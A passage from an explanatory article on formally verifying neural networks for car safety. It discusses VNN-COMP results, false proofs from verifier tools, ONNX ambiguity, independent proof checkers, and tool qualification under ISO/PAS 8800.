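A larger cost is that a network designed for proofs may be worse at its job. These are the results that Ladner and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs:

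| Network and ε | Correct in ordinary tests | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Greater width, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

At ε = 2/255, the wider network was more accurate, but the verifier proved fewer of its results and ran out of time more than twice as often. A company that selected networks by the share of results proved would choose the less accurate one.

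The loss of accuracy grows steeply with ε. The noisy camera in the earlier example needed ε = 5/255, and at 8/255 the network misclassifies more than two in five ordinary photographs. A pedestrian detector may lose less accuracy than a classifier with ten labels, but if it loses any, the carmaker has to weigh more missed pedestrians in normal driving against a guarantee for unusual noise. The company can avoid this loss by verifying the network it would have built anyway, but that will probably produce fewer proofs.

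### Why a verifier's result needs support

Rounding can make a correct proof fail in the car, as it did for the toy detector on a less precise chip. An engineer who knows that the rounding errors in the margin m never exceed 0.001 can require a proof of m > 0.001 instead of m > 0, so that the result also holds in the car. The largest change that passes then falls only slightly, from just under 0.15 to just under 0.1495.

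This kind of problem occurred in the competition's results for adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs for the 50 tasks, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, each of these tools must have contradicted α,β-CROWN on at least one task, yet the organisers penalised none of them.

The likely reason is a new scoring rule. A counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. The rule is reasonable in a competition, but in a safety argument, somebody would have to find out whether the car's own computer makes the mistake.

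Errors can also enter before the verifier starts. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the verifier checks a copy of the network translated into ONNX, an exchange format with no formally defined meaning. They note that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence, without a proper mathematical definition.

The property needs translating as well. In the competition's original format, one line of mathematics can become a couple of thousand lines of text, and the user has to describe a violation instead of the desired behaviour. The tool reports a proof when it finds that no input fits this description. If an engineer mistypes the limits so that a brightness must be above 0.9 and below 0.7, no input fits, and even a sound verifier will report a proof for any network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the format, with a formal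 grammar and stricter types, was widely adopted in 2026. It makes files less ambiguous, but an engineer can still enter the wrong limits.

The word "proved" also covers results of very different quality. SobolBox, one of the competing tools, estimates a network's range of outputs from samples. Its developer describes the resulting verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", so they count as test results in an assurance argument. The competition nevertheless counted 204 of them as verified properties, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise such a verdict only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

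This rule can give little protection, as a benchmark of small vision transformers shows. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, taking about a second each, while the competition's winner reported 123. The benchmark's developers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. It may still have a better method for these networks.

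Tasks with known answers are a better check. In the version of SoundnessBench used in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every task had a counterexample, so a verifier that reported a proof probably had a bug. Another benchmark consists of 100 logic puzzles with known solutions, encoded as networks. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered all 100 correctly, but 94 of its results on other benchmarks were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Passing one set of known tasks is therefore only modest evidence that a verifier is reliable.

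### Checking the proof instead of the tool

A company could have the verifier record its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the toy detector with changes of up to 0.1, the record would need only the two cases from the split on the second ReLU, with the formula for m and the input limits used in each case.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole domain, that both formulas match the network, and that the arithmetic is right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases. A bug in the verifier's search can waste time or produce a record that fails the check, but a correct checker will reject any false proof.

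The drawback is that these records can be very large, because a difficult proof may have millions of cases. Research on producing them is growing, according to Ladner and colleagues, but the competition doesn't yet require them. Until it does, running a second verifier is an easier safeguard, provided that the two tools don't share much code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, both use the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in it could cause errors in both.

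### Tool confidence under ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in software tools. ISO sells the full text, but the free preview omits the clause's requirements, so free sources give only second-hand accounts of what it requires of a verifier. Validas, which specialises in tool qualification, writes in its own text titled *ISO/PAS 8800* that the principles of Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 apply directly, and it includes verification tools among the tools used in AI development. Validas has a commercial interest in the subject, but its reading fits the way ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262.

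As engineers usually explain Clause 11, the confidence needed in a tool depends on whether a fault in it could introduce a safety error or leave one undetected, and on how likely someone is to notice the fault. A verifier does badly on both criteria because a false proof can hide a dangerous failure and shows no visible sign of being wrong. A false counterexample is much less serious because running the network on it once exposes the mistake.

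How much qualification a verifier needs may therefore depend on how the company uses it. If engineers use it only to find counterexamples, a bug may waste their time or make them miss a counterexample. If the proof is the only evidence that noise can't make the network miss a pedestrian, the claim depends entirely on the verifier. Testing the same claim makes some errors easier to notice, but it wouldn't expose a false proof if the real failures are too rare for the tests to find. An independent proof checker would help more, and the company could then focus its qualification work on the checker, which is a much smaller program.

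Checking proofs independently could matter more as AI writes the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was a new tool that its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It had no incorrect results in the main part of the competition. An assessor who judges tools by how carefully people wrote and reviewed the code would have difficulty assessing Vibecheck, but could still accept one of its proofs if a trusted checker confirmed it.
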